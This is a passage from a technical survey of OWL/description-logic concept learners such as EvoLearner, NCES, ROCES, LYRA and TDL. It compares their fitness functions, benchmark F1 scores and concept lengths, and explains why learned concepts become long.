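Crossover can help in the family of six. A walk from Ben can produce Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃hasSibling.Female)), because one of his sisters is a parent and the other is not. A walk from Carl can produce Male ⊓ ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent. The first concept covers only Ben, and the second covers only Carl. If crossover replaces ∃hasSibling.Female in the first concept with ∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent from the second, it produces the correct definition of an uncle in a single step. CELOE reached the same formula through a concept with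 a lower score.

The walks produce only "and", "or", "some" and conditions on data values. Mutation can also introduce "not", "all" or a count, because it uses random trees. Nearly all good solutions on Hepatitis need such constructs. When Heindorf and colleagues tried three other mutation operators, which introduce these constructs rarely or never, F1 on Hepatitis fell from 0.79 to between 0.40 and 0.53.

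### The fitness formula

EvoLearner scores a concept C by

fitness(C) = 2,048 · accuracy(C) − number of nodes in the tree of C

In the family of six, the correct definition has eight nodes and an accuracy of 1, so its fitness is 2,040. Ben's original concept has seven nodes and an accuracy of 5/6, so its fitness is about 1,700.

EvoLearner penalises one extra node as much as a loss of 1/2,048, or about 0.0005, in accuracy. CELOE's typical penalty of 0.05 per symbol is about a hundred times larger, although the two programs measure length and quality differently. The effect of EvoLearner's penalty also depends on the number of examples. In ten-fold cross-validation on Carcinogenesis, each round has about 268 training examples, so classifying one more correctly offsets up to seven extra nodes. On Mutagenesis, with about 38, it offsets more than 50. The pressure towards short concepts is therefore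 weakest when there are few examples, which is also when a long concept can most easily fit them by chance. A separate rule limits the depth of a tree to 17, but readable formulas rarely reach that depth.

### Choosing numeric thresholds

Many useful conditions compare a number with a threshold. The concept that EvoLearner found for goalkeepers in the Premier League data is one of them:

Player ⊓ ∃has_action.(shots_on_target_conceded ≥ 2)

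EvoLearner chooses its thresholds by *information gain*, a measure that decision trees also use. It depends on the entropy H(E) of a set of examples E, which is zero if all the examples have the same label and highest if half are positive. With p as the share of positives:

H(E) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log (1 − p)

A threshold divides E into a lower part E_L and an upper part E_R. Its information gain is the resulting drop in average entropy:

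IG = H(E) − (|E_L| / |E| · H(E_L) + |E_R| / |E| · H(E_R))

Suppose four players conceded 0, 1, 3 and 5 shots, and the last two are goalkeepers. The candidate thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values: 0.5, 2 and 4. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy before the split is 1. A threshold of 2 separates the goalkeepers from the outfield players, so the gain is 1. A threshold of 0.5 leaves one outfield player grouped with the goalkeepers, so the gain is only 0.31.

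The program then splits the resulting groups again, as a decision tree would, until it has up to ten thresholds for each property. This took less than a second on every data set. DL-Learner, by contrast, divides the values into bins with roughly equal numbers of examples, regardless of which examples are positive.

### What the walks and the data values contribute

Heindorf and colleagues removed each of the two new components in turn. In place of the walks, they used a standard method that generates random trees. The table gives the F1 on held-out examples in their 2022 tests, next to the score of ⊤:

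| Data set | ⊤ | EvoLearner | Without walks | Without data values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Family | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.87 | has none |
| Hepatitis | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Lymphography | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.83 | has none |
| Mammographic | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mutagenesis | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| NCTRER | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Premier League | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
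| Pyrimidine | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Data values matter more than the walks. Without data values, F1 falls on all seven data sets that contain them, and on six of the seven it is no higher than the F1 of ⊤. This comparison is somewhat unfair to EvoLearner, which optimises accuracy rather than F1. On Carcinogenesis, even the full program has the same F1 as ⊤, but its accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.54 for ⊤.

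The walks help most on Family, Hepatitis and Carcinogenesis, where good concepts have to combine roles. They make no difference on Mutagenesis and NCTRER, where the right threshold on one property solves the problem. On these two, the first population almost always contained the solution. Over seven of the data sets, average F1 was 0.83 right after the walks and 0.88 after five seconds of evolution.

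### NCES: from examples to a formula without search

CELOE and EvoLearner start every problem from scratch, however many they have already solved on the same knowledge base. Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Class Expression Synthesis*, treat concept learning as a translation task, from sets of examples into description logic. NCES works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns every individual in the knowledge base into a list of 40 numbers.
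2. A neural network receives the embeddings of the positive and the negative examples and processes the two sets separately.
3. The network merges the results and outputs a table of scores, with one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every position in the formula.
4. The program picks the highest-scoring token in each column and joins them from left to right. It cuts the formula off at the first padding token, which marks the end.

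The tokens are the concept names and roles of the knowledge base, the logical symbols, brackets, dots and spaces. The network produces all the scores in a single pass. The program retrieves no members, so it never tests whether the formula covers the examples. Picking the best token in each column also doesn't guarantee that the brackets match.

A set of examples has no order, and the answer for Ben and Carl should be the same as for Carl and Ben. Kouagou and colleagues therefore use a *Set Transformer*, a network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. Its main operation is attention:

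Att(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q · Kᵀ) · V

Q, K and V are matrices computed from the embeddings, with one row per example. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ gives a number for every pair of examples, and softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1 in each row. The output for each example is a weighted average of the rows of V. The network can thus compare examples with each other, whereas DRILL averages them before its network receives them. To save computation, the network compares examples through 32 trainable vectors instead of comparing up to 1,000 examples directly.

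Kouagou and colleagues also tested two older types of network, LSTM and GRU, which process the examples in sequence. Averaging the scores of several networks usually gave better formulas than any one network did.

### Where the training pairs come from

NCES trains on automatically labeled data. A refinement operator generates thousands of concepts from the knowledge base, and a filter drops any concept for which it has kept a shorter equivalent. A closed-world reasoner then computes the members of each remaining concept. Members serve as positive examples and all other individuals as negative ones. The program draws a sample of up to 1,000 individuals from the two groups combined and pairs it with the concept's formula to form a training pair. Carcinogenesis yielded 9,662 pairs and Mutagenesis 2,138.

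During training, the program compares the network's output with the original formula, token by token. It does not measure how well the output classifies the examples. If the target is Male ⊓ Parent, the equivalent Parent ⊓ Male counts as wrong in two positions. The loss contains no length penalty, so any preference for short formulas has to come from the training pairs.

NCES cannot produce a concept with more tokens than its score table has columns, and the 2023 version had 32 columns. Brackets, dots and spaces also count as tokens. The uncle definition has 11 symbols by the usual count, but takes 29 tokens when written in the style of the paper's examples. NCES can therefore produce hardly anything longer than that definition. The limit rules out concepts with hundreds of symbols, but also any correct definition that needs more than 32 tokens.

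### What NCES2 adds

NCES is limited to ALC and needs embeddings from a separate model. *Neural Class Expression Synthesis in ALCHIQ(D)*, by Kouagou, Heindorf and colleagues, removed both restrictions in the same year with NCES2. Besides counting and data values, ALCHIQ(D) includes role hierarchies (H) and inverse roles (I), such as "is a child of" for hasChild. NCES2 trains the embedding model and the formula generator together, minimising the average of their two losses. It also includes each training problem twice, with different samples of examples, and raises the limit to 48 tokens. It represents numbers as tokens too, using evenly spaced bins between the lowest and highest value in the knowledge base. This is cruder than EvoLearner's method, which fits the thresholds to the examples.

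The next table gives the average F1 from both 2023 papers. Semantic Bible describes people and places in the New Testament, and Vicodi describes European history.

| Test | Learner | Carcinogenesis | Mutagenesis | Semantic Bible | Vicodi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, problems in ALC | CELOE | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| | EvoLearner | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| | NCES, one network | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
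| | NCES, three networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Second paper, problems in ALCHIQ(D) | CELOE | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| | EvoLearner | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| | NCES, one network | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| | NCES2, one network | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| | NCES2, three networks | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The generators do best on the two largest knowledge bases, Carcinogenesis and Vicodi, which also supply the most training pairs. On the other two, search still does better. Scores also vary widely around the averages. On Carcinogenesis, a single NCES2 network has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for EvoLearner, so the network must have failed badly on some problems.

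The second set of tests puts NCES at a disadvantage because some problems have no exact solution in ALC. But the richer language does not explain all of the improvement. Without the second sample of examples, NCES2's F1 on Mutagenesis dropped from 0.77 to 0.53, below that of NCES.

### ROCES and small sets of examples

NCES2 trains on samples of up to 1,000 examples, but an engineer who labels individuals by hand may provide only a dozen or so. When Kouagou and colleagues gave NCES2 just 16 examples per problem in 2024, its F1 on Carcinogenesis fell from 0.91 to 0.15.

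ROCES, their remedy, keeps the same network but changes how it is trained. At each training step, the program draws a new sample size for the positive examples from the list k, 2k, 3k and so on, up to all of them, and does the same for the negatives. The probability of drawing a size is proportional to 1 divided by its place in the list. With four sizes, the smallest is drawn 48 percent of the time and the largest 12 percent. The network has to produce the original formula from whatever sample it receives.

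| F1 in 2024 | Examples | Carcinogenesis | Mutagenesis | Semantic Bible | Vicodi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLearner | 16 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| NCES2 | 16 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| ROCES | 16 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| EvoLearner | 64 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| NCES2 | 64 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| ROCES | 64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| EvoLearner | all | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
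| NCES2 | all | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ROCES | all | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The score of 0.92 on Carcinogenesis is surprisingly high, because many different formulas fit any 16 examples. ROCES probably benefits because the test problems come from the same kind of generator as its training problems. The network can learn which formulas this generator tends to produce, information that EvoLearner doesn't have.

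### Problems that no generator made

In his dissertation, Kouagou (2025), in *Fast Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Class Expression Learning*, also tested the programs on problems from outside the generator. For each one, the network made 100 predictions and the program kept the formula with the highest F1 on the training examples, which brings back a small search. The F1 on held-out examples was:

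| Target | NCES | NCES2 | ROCES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mutagenesis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These results are much weaker. In DRILL's published trace, the single name Male already had an F1 of 0.88 on Uncle, and ⊤ scores 0.70 on Carcinogenesis. Kouagou attributes the low scores on the two chemical problems to their known difficulty, but that cannot fully explain the Mutagenesis result, because CLIP, a refinement search from the same dissertation, reached 0.92 there under the same kind of cross-validation. CLIP also reached 0.93 on Uncle. High scores on generated problems are therefore weak evidence that a neural generator will find a good concept for a question someone actually has.

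### LYRA: two agents that assemble a concept

*LYRA* (Abdulmaqsod, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) returns to learning on each problem separately. It uses reinforcement learning with two agents, each with its own decision network. The starting concept comes from a one-step random walk from a positive example. At each step, the agents can add a concept name, a role with a quantifier or count, or a condition on a data value, or they can stop. Each agent spreads its belief over sets of options, such as "Molecule" and "Molecule or Bond", and a formula called Dempster's rule merges the two distributions into a joint choice.

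The reward at each step is F1 + 1/length. The 1/length bonus favours very short concepts but hardly distinguishes between longer ones. Going from one symbol to two lowers the bonus by 0.5, while going from ten to eleven lowers it by less than 0.01.

| Data set | F1, LYRA | F1, EvoLearner | Length, LYRA | Length, EvoLearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.98 | run failed | 8.0 | – |
| NCTRER | 0.97 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
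| Mutagenesis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Suramin | 0.67 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Hepatitis | 0.66 | 0.53 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.72 | 0.69 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Mammographic | 0.78 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Animals | 1.00 | run failed | 1.0 | – |

Abdulmaqsod and colleagues report that LYRA outperformed the other learners on seven of eight data sets, but their table shows six wins, a tie on Mutagenesis and a loss to EvoLearner on NCTRER. EvoLearner crashed on two of the six data sets LYRA won. It also scored well below the 0.79 on Hepatitis and 0.81 on Mammographic that Heindorf and colleagues measured for it in 2022, and those older scores are higher than LYRA's. The two papers used different implementations and test procedures, so it is unclear which program is better. LYRA's concepts are short, with an average length of at most eight on every data set.

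### What the user supplies and waits for

All these programs need a knowledge base and two sets of examples. They differ in how much work comes before the first answer:

| Program | Before the first problem | Time per problem | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLearner | nothing further | 17 to 237 seconds on average | ALCQ(D) |
| NCES | embeddings and 0.1 to 1.2 hours of training per network | under half a second | ALC |
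| NCES2 | 0.4 to 5.6 hours of training per network | 0.1 seconds or less | ALCHIQ(D) |
| ROCES | training, with twice as many passes over the data as NCES2 | 0.1 seconds or less | ALCHIQ(D) |
| LYRA | nothing further | a period of exploration on each problem | ALCQ(D) |

The times for EvoLearner and NCES2 are averages over the four knowledge bases in the 2023 tests, and NCES2 was trained on a graphics processor. In the first NCES paper, Kouagou and colleagues calculate that on Carcinogenesis, training one network saves time overall if there are at least 13 problems to solve, compared with CELOE, or at least 69, compared with EvoLearner. By the same calculation, the three NCES2 networks, which took almost six hours to train on Carcinogenesis, save time compared with EvoLearner from about 340 problems. The calculation leaves out the time to generate the training pairs. For NCES2, a reasoner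 has to compute the members of every generated concept, which Kouagou and colleagues consider impractical for a knowledge base as large as DBpedia.

The training is also tied to one knowledge base. The network can output only names from the vocabulary it was trained with, so a concept name added later cannot appear in any formula without retraining. EvoLearner is more practical for a single question or a knowledge base that changes often, while a neural generator suits a service that answers many questions about a large and stable knowledge base.

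### A readable formula from an opaque process

An NCES formula is as transparent as one from CELOE, because anyone can read it, retrieve its members and check them against the examples. NCES does not run this check, so it is worth running on every formula.

It is harder to find out why the learner chose this formula over another. CELOE can list the concepts it considered with their scores. EvoLearner's choices involve chance, but anyone can recompute the fitness of its final concept and compare it with that of a rival. NCES produces its formula without such a score, using a network of roughly a million weights (1.2 to 3.6 million in NCES2).

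One of the test problems on Mutagenesis shows why this can matter. The target was

(Atom ⊓ (Tin ⊔ ¬Carbon-25)) ⊔ ∃inBond.¬Carbon-10

and NCES2 returned

(Atom ⊓ (Oxygen-45 ⊔ ¬Oxygen)) ⊔ ∃inBond.¬Carbon-10

with an F1 of 0.97. A chemist could easily read the second formula and conclude that oxygen plays a role in the classification, although the target does not mention it. EvoLearner's answer, Atom ⊔ ∃inBond.Atom, was shorter and had a slightly higher F1. Nothing in the output of NCES2 indicates whether the examples pointed to oxygen or whether the network had merely learned that such names often appear in this position.

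LYRA provides a little more information, because the agents' beliefs give a lower and an upper bound for each option, such as 0.55 and 0.70 for adding the name Molecule. A wide gap indicates that there was little evidence. But these numbers also come from neural networks. They measure how confident the agents were in adding Molecule, but don't show which facts about the examples led to that confidence.

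## Why learned concepts become long

Learned concepts range from three symbols to more than a thousand, and hardly anyone would read the longest ones in full. Concepts grow long partly because the problem is difficult, but much of the length comes from how the program searches.

### Length and accuracy on nine data sets

In their 2022 tests, Heindorf and colleagues recorded the length of each learned concept along with its accuracy on held-out examples. They compared EvoLearner with CELOE, OCEL and SPaCEL, a learner that assembles a concept from many partial descriptions. Each program had five minutes per round of ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the mean length in symbols, with the accuracy in brackets:

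| Data set | Accuracy of ⊤ | CELOE | OCEL | EvoLearner | SPaCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.54 | 3.9 (0.55) | no result | 23.5 (0.64) | 1,093 (0.51) |
| Family | 0.50 | 9.0 (0.97) | 13.2 (1.00) | 10.9 (1.00) | 15.6 (0.97) |
| Hepatitis | 0.41 | 4.3 (0.49) | no result | 19.8 (0.82) | no result |
| Lymphography | 0.55 | 9.4 (0.70) | 11.2 (0.85) | 14.4 (0.81) | 172 (0.71) |
| Mammographic | 0.46 | 7.0 (0.49) | 8.0 (0.82) | 20.4 (0.83) | 1,547 (0.70) |
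| Mutagenesis | 0.31 | 3.0 (0.94) | no result | 3.0 (1.00) | 3.0 (1.00) |
| NCTRER | 0.58 | 3.7 (0.59) | 7.0 (0.94) | 3.0 (1.00) | 3.0 (1.00) |
| Premier League | 0.49 | 9.0 (0.99) | 5.0 (0.85) | 7.0 (1.00) | 20.0 (0.98) |
| Pyrimidine | 0.50 | 10.6 (0.82) | 6.6 (0.85) | 11.4 (0.90) | 19.7 (0.87) |

CELOE's concepts are short on every data set, but on Carcinogenesis, Mammographic and NCTRER their accuracy is within 0.03 of ⊤'s, which accepts every example. On Hepatitis, CELOE beats ⊤ by 0.08 but does worse than ⊥, which rejects every patient and scores 0.59. On the other five data sets, CELOE clearly beats both trivial baselines with concepts of 3 to 11 symbols.

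A long concept can be just as uninformative. SPaCEL's concept for Carcinogenesis has 1,093 symbols and scores 0.51, lower than ⊤ does. On Mammographic, its concept has 1,547 symbols and scores 0.70, while OCEL's has eight symbols and scores 0.82.

Longer concepts sometimes classify better. On Hepatitis, EvoLearner's concepts have 19.8 symbols and score 0.82, while CELOE's have 4.3 symbols and score only 0.49. OCEL's fully accurate concepts for aunts and cousins were also much longer than the rough ones from other learners. But on Mutagenesis and NCTRER, a single three-symbol condition on a data value classifies every example correctly. CELOE's concepts on NCTRER were slightly longer than three symbols and hardly better than ⊤.

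Sieger and colleagues cite these tests when they write that learned concepts "often exceed 20 tokens, sometimes as many as 1,000". Only six of the table's 32 mean lengths are above 20, and four of those belong to SPaCEL, including both values above 1,000. The median is about nine, so the remark describes SPaCEL much better than concept learners in general. Individual concepts can be longer than the mean, however. EvoLearner's mean on Hepatitis has a standard deviation of 7.2, so many of the individual concepts must have had more than 20 symbols. The word "tokens" is also ambiguous, since NCES would count 29 of them in the 11-symbol definition of an uncle.

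The same learner can produce concepts of very different lengths in different tests. When Funk and colleagues ran a newer implementation of EvoLearner in 2026, its concepts on Carcinogenesis had an average size of 5.5, compared with 23.5 in the earlier test, and F1 was almost the same (0.71, compared with 0.70). On Mammographic, the average size fell from 20.4 to 3.2 and F1 from 0.81 to 0.78. Part of the difference comes from the counting rules. A condition such as amesTestPositive = true has three symbols but seems to count as one unit in the newer figures. This can reduce a length by a factor of three at most, but the averages fell by factors of about four and six, so at least some of the symbols in the older concepts were unnecessary.

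### How much accuracy a symbol has to buy

EvoLearner's fitness formula subtracts one point per node from 2,048 times the accuracy. Classifying one more of n training examples correctly therefore adds 2,048/n points, enough to offset 30 extra nodes on Family (68 training examples per round), 7 on Carcinogenesis (268) and 2 on Mammographic (865).

A branch such as "⊔ ∃hasStructure.Halide" has three nodes. Adding it raises the score on Carcinogenesis even if it corrects the classification of only one molecule. On Mammographic, a branch of the same size has to correct the classification of at least two patients to raise the score.

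CELOE penalizes each symbol far more heavily. With accuracy as its quality measure and the typical weights (0.05 per symbol and 0.3 for improvement), an extra symbol has to correct the classification of about ten examples on Carcinogenesis, and more than 30 on Mammographic, before the score rises. The score only determines which concept CELOE refines next, but this is probably enough to keep a five-minute search among short concepts.

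Concepts don't grow long just because extra nodes are easy to justify. A much smaller improvement justifies an extra node on Family than on Mammographic, but EvoLearner's concepts on Family are only about half as long. The correct definition of an uncle classifies everyone correctly, so more nodes can't improve accuracy. When a short formula misclassifies many examples, small gains in accuracy can add up to justify many more nodes. On Carcinogenesis, raising accuracy from 0.54 to 1 would justify more than 900 nodes, if the search could find them.

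Heindorf and colleagues also tried weights between 1,024 and 8,192 and obtained similar results over a wide range. Smaller weights, which penalize nodes more heavily, lowered F1 slightly. Larger weights helped on only a few data sets.

A user can test the parts of a concept by deleting one at a time and counting how many training examples the concept then classifies differently. If only one or two change, the learner probably included that part because the length penalty was low.

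### Many descriptions joined with "or"

Tran, Dietrich and colleagues (2017) designed SPaCEL, in *Parallel Symmetric Class Expression Learning*, for data in which a general rule has a few exceptions, such as penguins to the rule that birds can fly. A related algorithm in *Two-way Parallel Class Expression Learning* (2012) searches downward for descriptions of positive examples and descriptions of negative examples, and combines the two groups only at the end.

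Excluding exceptions from a general concept saves symbols if the exceptions follow a pattern. Bird ⊓ ¬Penguin has only four symbols, while a union of all flying species would be far longer. But if the exceptions have nothing in common, each may need its own description. A union of m descriptions averaging ℓ symbols each has length mℓ + m − 1, so the concept grows linearly with the number of descriptions.

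SPaCEL's results fit this explanation. On Mutagenesis and NCTRER, where one condition covers all the positive examples, its concepts have three symbols. On Carcinogenesis, each round has about 146 positive training examples, so 1,093 symbols amount to 7.5 per example, enough for a separate short description of each molecule. SPaCEL finished in under a second on every data set except Carcinogenesis, Lymphography and Mammographic, the same three on which its concepts have more than 100 symbols. Heindorf and colleagues inspected the concepts by hand and found many redundant parts.

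TDL, a learner based on decision trees, also joins partial descriptions. Demir, Yekini and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Tree-Based OWL Class Expression Learner over Large Graphs*. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the facts that directly involve each example and turn them into yes-or-no conditions, such as ∃hasSibling.Father or ∃hasChild.{Julia}.
2. Train a standard decision tree on these conditions.
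3. Follow each positive example through the tree and join the conditions on its path with "and", adding "not" wherever the example fails a condition.
4. Join the different paths with "or".

The method needs no search through candidate concepts. This makes it fast enough for DBpedia, with its 1.1 billion facts, where the other learners in the comparison ran out of memory. The cost is repetition. For the concept of an aunt, Demir and colleagues give three paths:

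- Female ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Father
- Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.Father ⊓ ∃married.Brother
- Female ⊓ ¬∃hasSibling.Father ⊓ ¬∃married.Brother ⊓ ∃hasSibling.Mother

Joined with "or", they have 32 symbols. But the negated conditions are unnecessary, because a woman who fails the second path for having a brother who is a father is already covered by the first. The following concept has the same members and only 13 symbols:

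Female ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Father) ⊔ (∃married.Brother) ⊔ (∃hasSibling.Mother))

The gap widens quickly because each path repeats all the conditions before it. In a chain of ten such tests, the paths add up to 284 symbols, while the simplified version has 41.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that TDL's concepts can grow quite large, but don't report lengths. Funk and colleagues measured them in 2026 and compared TDL with bounded fitting, their own method, which tries concepts of size 1, then size 2 and so on:

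| Data set | Size, TDL | F1, TDL | Size, bounded fitting | F1, bounded fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 880 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0.73 |
| Hepatitis | 1,437 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| Lymphography | 112 | 0.82 | 10.0 | 0.83 |
| Mammographic | 5,781 | 0.69 | 9.1 | 0.81 |
| Premier League | 298 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Pyrimidine | 16 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 0.95 |

Funk and colleagues point out that the comparison puts TDL at a disadvantage, because TDL can't use numeric values and they switched off conditions that name individuals, such as {Julia}. On Premier League, where the number of shots conceded identifies the goalkeepers, TDL had to use other facts. Even so, the table shows that much shorter concepts with similar or better scores existed on all six data sets.

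A preference for shallow formulas can also produce long lists. Funk and colleagues proved this in 2025 with an artificial example. Every individual starts a path of n links, each randomly labelled r or s. The positive examples also start a chain of n + 1 links labelled t, and the negative ones do not. The correct concept, "starts a chain of n + 1 t-links", has n + 2 nodes. A learner that minimises nesting depth will avoid it, because a union that lists the random path of every positive example is one level shallower. With m positive examples, this union has m(n + 2) − 1 nodes. For ten links and 50 positive examples, that is 599 nodes instead of 12. The union fits all the training examples, but a concept this shallow does no better than random guessing on unseen individuals.

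### Parts left over from the search

Some parts of a concept remain simply because the program has not yet removed them. Heindorf and colleagues traced one EvoLearner run on the uncle problem and list the best concept at several points:

| Generation | Length | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.941 | 0.875 | Brother ⊔ ∃married.Sister |
| 9 | 16 | 0.970 | 0.750 | Male ⊓ ((∃married.∃hasSibling.Daughter) ⊔ (∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.(≤1 hasParent.Male))) |
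| 11 | 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.(≤1 hasParent.Daughter)) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.(≤2 hasParent.Male))) |
| 18 | 15 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.Child) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.Child)) |
| 23 | 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.∃hasChild.Child) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)) |
| 29 | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Male ⊓ ((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)) |

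The held-out set has only eight people, so the drop from 0.875 to 0.750 is a difference of one person. The lengths are more informative. Up to generation 11, the concept grows as it becomes more accurate. After that, its accuracy cannot improve, so only shortening it can raise its score. Heindorf and colleagues observed the same growth and shrinkage on many data sets.

The 21-symbol concept contains two conditions that exclude nobody. "At most one parent who is a daughter" is true of anyone with one mother, and "at most two male parents" is true of everyone. Each condition uses four symbols, so replacing each with the name Child shortens the concept from 21 symbols to 15. Child is also redundant, because it is applied only to someone's child, but the syntax requires a concept after the quantifier's dot.

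If the run had stopped at generation 11, the user would have received a perfect classifier almost twice as long as necessary. A reader might also not have understood how the number of male parents relates to being an uncle. On noisy data, accuracy never reaches 1, so the search can keep adding new parts while it removes old ones. This may be one reason EvoLearner's concepts were much longer on Carcinogenesis than on Family.

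The concepts a learner starts with also affect the length of its results. EvoLearner builds its first concepts from up to two facts about a positive example. When Heindorf and colleagues raised this limit to four or six, the final concepts became longer without a significant gain in F1.

To check whether a part of a concept is leftover, a user can replace it with ⊤ and retrieve the members again. If the members stay the same, the part makes no difference for the individuals currently in the knowledge base. It could still matter for individuals added later, so the user also has to consider whether any individual could fail to meet that condition.

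### Ideas without a name

The last two steps in the trace replace ∃hasChild.Child with Parent, which saves two symbols each time. The search could do this because the knowledge base already had the name Parent. If a knowledge base has no name for an idea, the idea has to be written out in full in every concept that uses it.

Sometimes a name is missing on purpose. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas*, study learning problems in which the user limits the vocabulary, for example to exclude gender and skin colour. In the family of six, suppose that a learner has to describe the uncles Ben and Carl without Male or Female. One concept that fits is

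((∃hasSibling.Parent) ⊓ ¬∃married.⊤) ⊔ (∃married.∃hasSibling.Parent)

The new formula has 14 symbols instead of 11. The extra condition, "not married", serves only to exclude Dora, who has the same sister as Ben. In this family the uncle is unmarried and the aunt is married, so "not married" stands in for "male". Removing a name can therefore make a concept harder to interpret as well as longer. The new formula would also be wrong about any married man whose sister has a child, unless his wife has a sibling with children too.

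A missing numeric threshold usually lengthens a concept, much as a missing name does, because the learner has to approximate the numeric condition with the names it has. In 2026, Funk and colleagues limited their program to concepts of size 8 and varied the number of numeric values it could use. On Mutagenesis, training accuracy was 0.88 with only yes-or-no properties, 0.95 with two numeric values and 1.00 with five.

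If a learned concept repeats the same sub-formula several times, the knowledge base may lack a name for it. If the sub-formula has exactly the same members as a named concept, the learner could probably have used that name instead, though the match could be a coincidence in a small data set.

### Noise

Suppose a short rule is correct but some of the labels are wrong. A learner that tries to fit every example must add an "or" branch to cover each positive example outside the rule and an "and not" exception to exclude each negative example inside it. Each addition needs enough symbols to single out the mislabelled individual. The length of the learned concept therefore depends mainly on the number of errors.

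On Mammographic, EvoLearner's concepts misclassify 17 percent of the held-out patients. If they misclassify the same share of the 865 training patients, about 147 are exceptions to the short rule. If each exception takes ten symbols to describe, a rough estimate of the total is almost 1,500 symbols, which is close to the length of SPaCEL's concepts.

Even a concept of moderate length can contain such repairs. One of EvoLearner's results on Carcinogenesis is

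(drosophila_slrl = true) ⊔ (amesTestPositive = true) ⊔ (≥4 hasStructure.Halide) ⊔ (chromaberr = false)

The first two conditions are positive results in laboratory tests for genetic damage. The last is a negative result in a test for damaged chromosomes, which one would expect to be evidence against a molecule being carcinogenic. This condition may be an accident of this data set.

The usual evidence of overfitting is a higher score on training examples than on held-out ones. On Carcinogenesis, Demir and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.97 for TDL when they trained and tested it on the same examples, but only 0.75 in cross-validation. EvoLearner fell from 0.81 to 0.71, and CELOE from 0.73 to 0.70, the same score as ⊤. On Lymphography, Heindorf and colleagues found that EvoLearner's long concepts had training scores above 0.9 and a held-out F1 of 0.84.

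Another warning sign is a concept length that varies widely between rounds of cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, so a concept that captures a real pattern should look similar in every round. EvoLearner's concepts have a mean length of 10.9 with a standard deviation of 1.9 on Family, compared with a mean of 14.4 and a standard deviation of 7.3 on Lymphography.

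However, a concept's length does not always indicate whether it overfits. TDL's concepts on Hepatitis had an average size of 1,437 and the highest F1 in the 2026 comparison. CELOE's short concepts on Pyrimidine got worse on held-out examples the longer the search ran, which Heindorf and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With only 36 training examples, a concept of about ten symbols can fit a chance pattern.

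### When a separating concept exists, and how large it has to be

The causes of length described so far come from the learner or the data. The logic also sets limits, which depend on whether any concept separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

Two individuals are *bisimilar* if they have the same concept names and every link from either one matches a link from the other that has the same role and leads to a bisimilar individual. If the logic can count, the links must match one to one. Funk and colleagues explain that, under the closed-world assumption, some concept in ALC with counting fits all the examples if and only if no positive example is bisimilar to a negative one.

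A concept can test only names and links, so it covers either both or neither of two bisimilar individuals. A perfect fit is therefore impossible if a positive example is bisimilar to a negative one. If no such pair exists, then for every positive example p and negative example n, some concept D(p, n) covers p but not n. For each p, joining these concepts with "and" gives a description that covers p and excludes every negative example. Joining those descriptions with "or" gives a perfect fit. But this construction uses one part for every pair. Carcinogenesis has about 146 positive and 122 negative training examples, so it would need almost 18,000 parts.

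In the family of six, no two people are bisimilar, so any division of them into positive and negative examples has a perfect concept, even an arbitrary division such as Anna and Emil against the rest. If Anna and Frank had a second son, Otto, he and Emil would each be a male with one brother and no other links. No concept could then cover one of them without the other, unless it used a nominal.

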